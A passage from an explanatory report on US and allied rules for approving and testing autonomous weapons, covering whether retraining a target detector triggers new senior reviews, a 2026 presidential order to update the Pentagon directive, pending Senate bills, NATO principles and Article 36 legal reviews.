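Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define that phrase. The old approval would probably cover retraining on stripes if it already included that aircraft type and anticipated repaints. Adding a new aircraft type is more likely to require another review. Developers therefore have good reason to describe expected paint changes and retraining in their first application, much as Pierson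 recommends.

Semi-autonomous weapons need the tests but not the senior approvals. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive those approvals, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

The 2023 version of these rules was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the update has since taken effect, so a team should check before relying on the 2023 version.

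A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up the fielding of weapons or compressed their testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. The outlet itself judged that the safeguards would depend heavily on the details of the new directive.

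Congress has also been working on rules. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Coons and Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that such rules had advanced in committee. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. That framework could apply to detectors that only analysts use, which the directive leaves out.

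The main shared rules among US allies are more general. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI call for testing throughout a system's life cycle, which would include updates. Most allies have also joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires a legal review of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The article doesn't specify when a software update makes a weapon new, so each country must decide whether a retrained detector needs another review. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle this, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.
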